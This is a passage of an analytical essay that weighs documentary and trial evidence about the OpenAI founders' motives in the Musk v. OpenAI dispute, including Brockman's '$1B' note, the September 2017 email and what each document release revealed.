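In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating, Brockman asked himself in his notes whether he would choose Musk as leader, then wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He went on to write that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics." The Mendocino Voice dates the entry to August, but the judge, who had the exhibit, dated it to September. OpenAI then had about 55 employees and no product. If Brockman had held the 11% that he and Sutskever proposed, the company would have had to be worth about $9 billion for his share to reach $1 billion.

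Brockman explained the line to the jury on May 4, 2026. Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports that he described a "fork in the road," at which the founders could accept Musk's terms or start their own company and compete with him. "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good," he said, and beyond that he would not have cared which path they took. He meant this as a defense, but it shows that money was one of the things he was weighing, because applying that threshold meant asking whether each path would get him to a billion dollars.

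Molo repeatedly asked Brockman about the other $29 billion, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed that Brockman "hasn't really answered." The question made headlines but is poor evidence about 2017. At the $852 billion valuation given in Newsday (2026), Brockman's $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of the company, a third of the percentage he had once proposed for himself. The stake is worth that much because OpenAI grew enormously, and it would be worth the same whether or not he had set out to get rich.

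The September 20 email is better evidence than the famous line because in it Sutskever and Brockman admit an embarrassing motive and say how it affected what they did. They told the two men they were bargaining with that they had let the prospect of a "financial return" in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough.

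The email also complicates Molo's story that greed led the founders to betray Musk. According to the email, the prospect of money had made them too willing to accept Musk's terms. Brockman's note suggests the opposite, since he thought those terms would wreck "the economics." Perhaps the terms had changed between the two documents, or perhaps Brockman cared more about his share than the joint email indicated.

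There is also evidence of other motives. When Molo asked about the $30 billion, Brockman testified that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. This is weak evidence, since a defendant could hardly say anything else. His November 2017 ranking of options is stronger evidence because he wrote it for himself. He ranked a well-funded nonprofit ahead of quitting to start something of their own, and someone interested only in money would probably have reversed that order.

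The rest of the record contains much less about the others' finances. Altman has repeatedly said that he holds no equity in OpenAI, though he has held stakes in companies that do business with it. Documents from 2017 raise questions about his ambition more than about money. The evidence about Musk depends on a remark reported in three versions, all from the people he was suing. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that Musk did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. In January 2026, it left out the point about equity and added that he felt he deserved a majority. Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026) reports that Brockman linked the $80 billion to Musk's wish for full control.

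The documents provide good evidence that personal gain was one motive for Brockman and Sutskever in 2017. They do not settle whether it was the main motive for turning OpenAI into a for-profit, or whether it was a motive at all for Altman and Musk.

### How each release changed the picture

| Release | Google | Recruiting | Control | Personal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, OpenAI's post | Musk's despair about Google's lead in 2018 | The $1 billion email and the openness email | The Tesla "cash cow" email | Nothing |
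| November 2024, Musk's amended complaint | Altman's first email and Musk's fears of DeepMind | Drafts of the launch announcement | Sutskever's objection and Musk's reply | The admission about financial return |
| December 2024, OpenAI's post | Plans to match Google's computing power | Little | Equity texts, board email and company registration | The $80 billion for Mars |
| January 2026, unsealed exhibits and OpenAI's post | Little | Little | Call notes and the wish to have Musk out | Brockman's $1 billion line |
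| April and May 2026, trial | Little | Brockman's email to Mayer | The proposed 11% stakes | Brockman's explanation and the size of his stake |

Registration papers released in December 2024 showed that Musk had set up a company himself five days before his September 20 demand that the others continue as a nonprofit. This overturned the reading, natural when the demand became public a month earlier, that he was a donor defending a charity against colleagues who wanted a company. An exhibit to his own complaint had already hinted at his role in setting up the company, as Gonzalez Rogers noted when she called the question of whether he had created a charitable trust a "toss-up."

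Musk's filing had already disclosed the full September 20 email, which shows that Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman as well as Musk. Read alone, OpenAI's March 2024 post gave the impression that the quarrel was about Musk's demands.

Brockman wrote in his notes that he and others wanted Musk out, and OpenAI admits that they privately considered taking him off the board. When the notes became public, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* took them as evidence of a plan to remove him, a reading that did not last. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever decided against removing Musk because it seemed right for the mission but wrong personally. Sutskever's moral qualms, recorded in the same notes, support Brockman's account, and Musk resigned three months later.

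### What is missing

Nearly everything in this record comes from four founders and Zilis. Musk sent congratulations to eight people on the day of the launch, including the researchers John Schulman, Andrej Karpathy and Diederik Kingma, but any replies they sent are not public. OpenAI had about 55 employees by July 2017. It wrote in December 2024 that "our team did not want to work at Tesla," without quoting any of them. The claim about recruiting depends especially on the employees' own accounts, since only they could say whether the mission had persuaded them to join. Hao's interviews with staff are the best substitute, though she asked them years later, when many had strong opinions about Altman.

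The founders also settled much of their business in conversation. The emails refer to phone calls, to a "tentative game plan" that Musk wanted to discuss over a weekend, and to meetings that left no notes. In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, Altman offered to tell Musk about fundraising and hardware but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email." If they had that conversation, it could bear directly on what Musk knew.

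Interviews can recover some spoken exchanges. OpenAI's timeline says that at his farewell meeting with staff in February 2018, Musk told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars. In 2023 Berber Jin and Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that a young researcher at the same meeting questioned whether Musk's plans for AI at Tesla were safe, and Musk called him a jackass. Both things may have happened, and OpenAI had no reason to include the insult in a post about fundraising.

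Most of Microsoft's internal discussion is missing too. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk the terms of Microsoft's first deal with OpenAI, $60 million of computing for $10 million. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned, Altman told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture in AI hardware, which prompted Kevin Scott to wonder what the donors knew. Microsoft agreed to invest 16 months later, and only a few messages from the intervening period have become public. By February 2022, OpenAI's restructuring plans included removing the nonprofit from "formal control." Records of what Altman told Microsoft about the nonprofit in 2018 and 2019 would help show whether he already saw its control as temporary.
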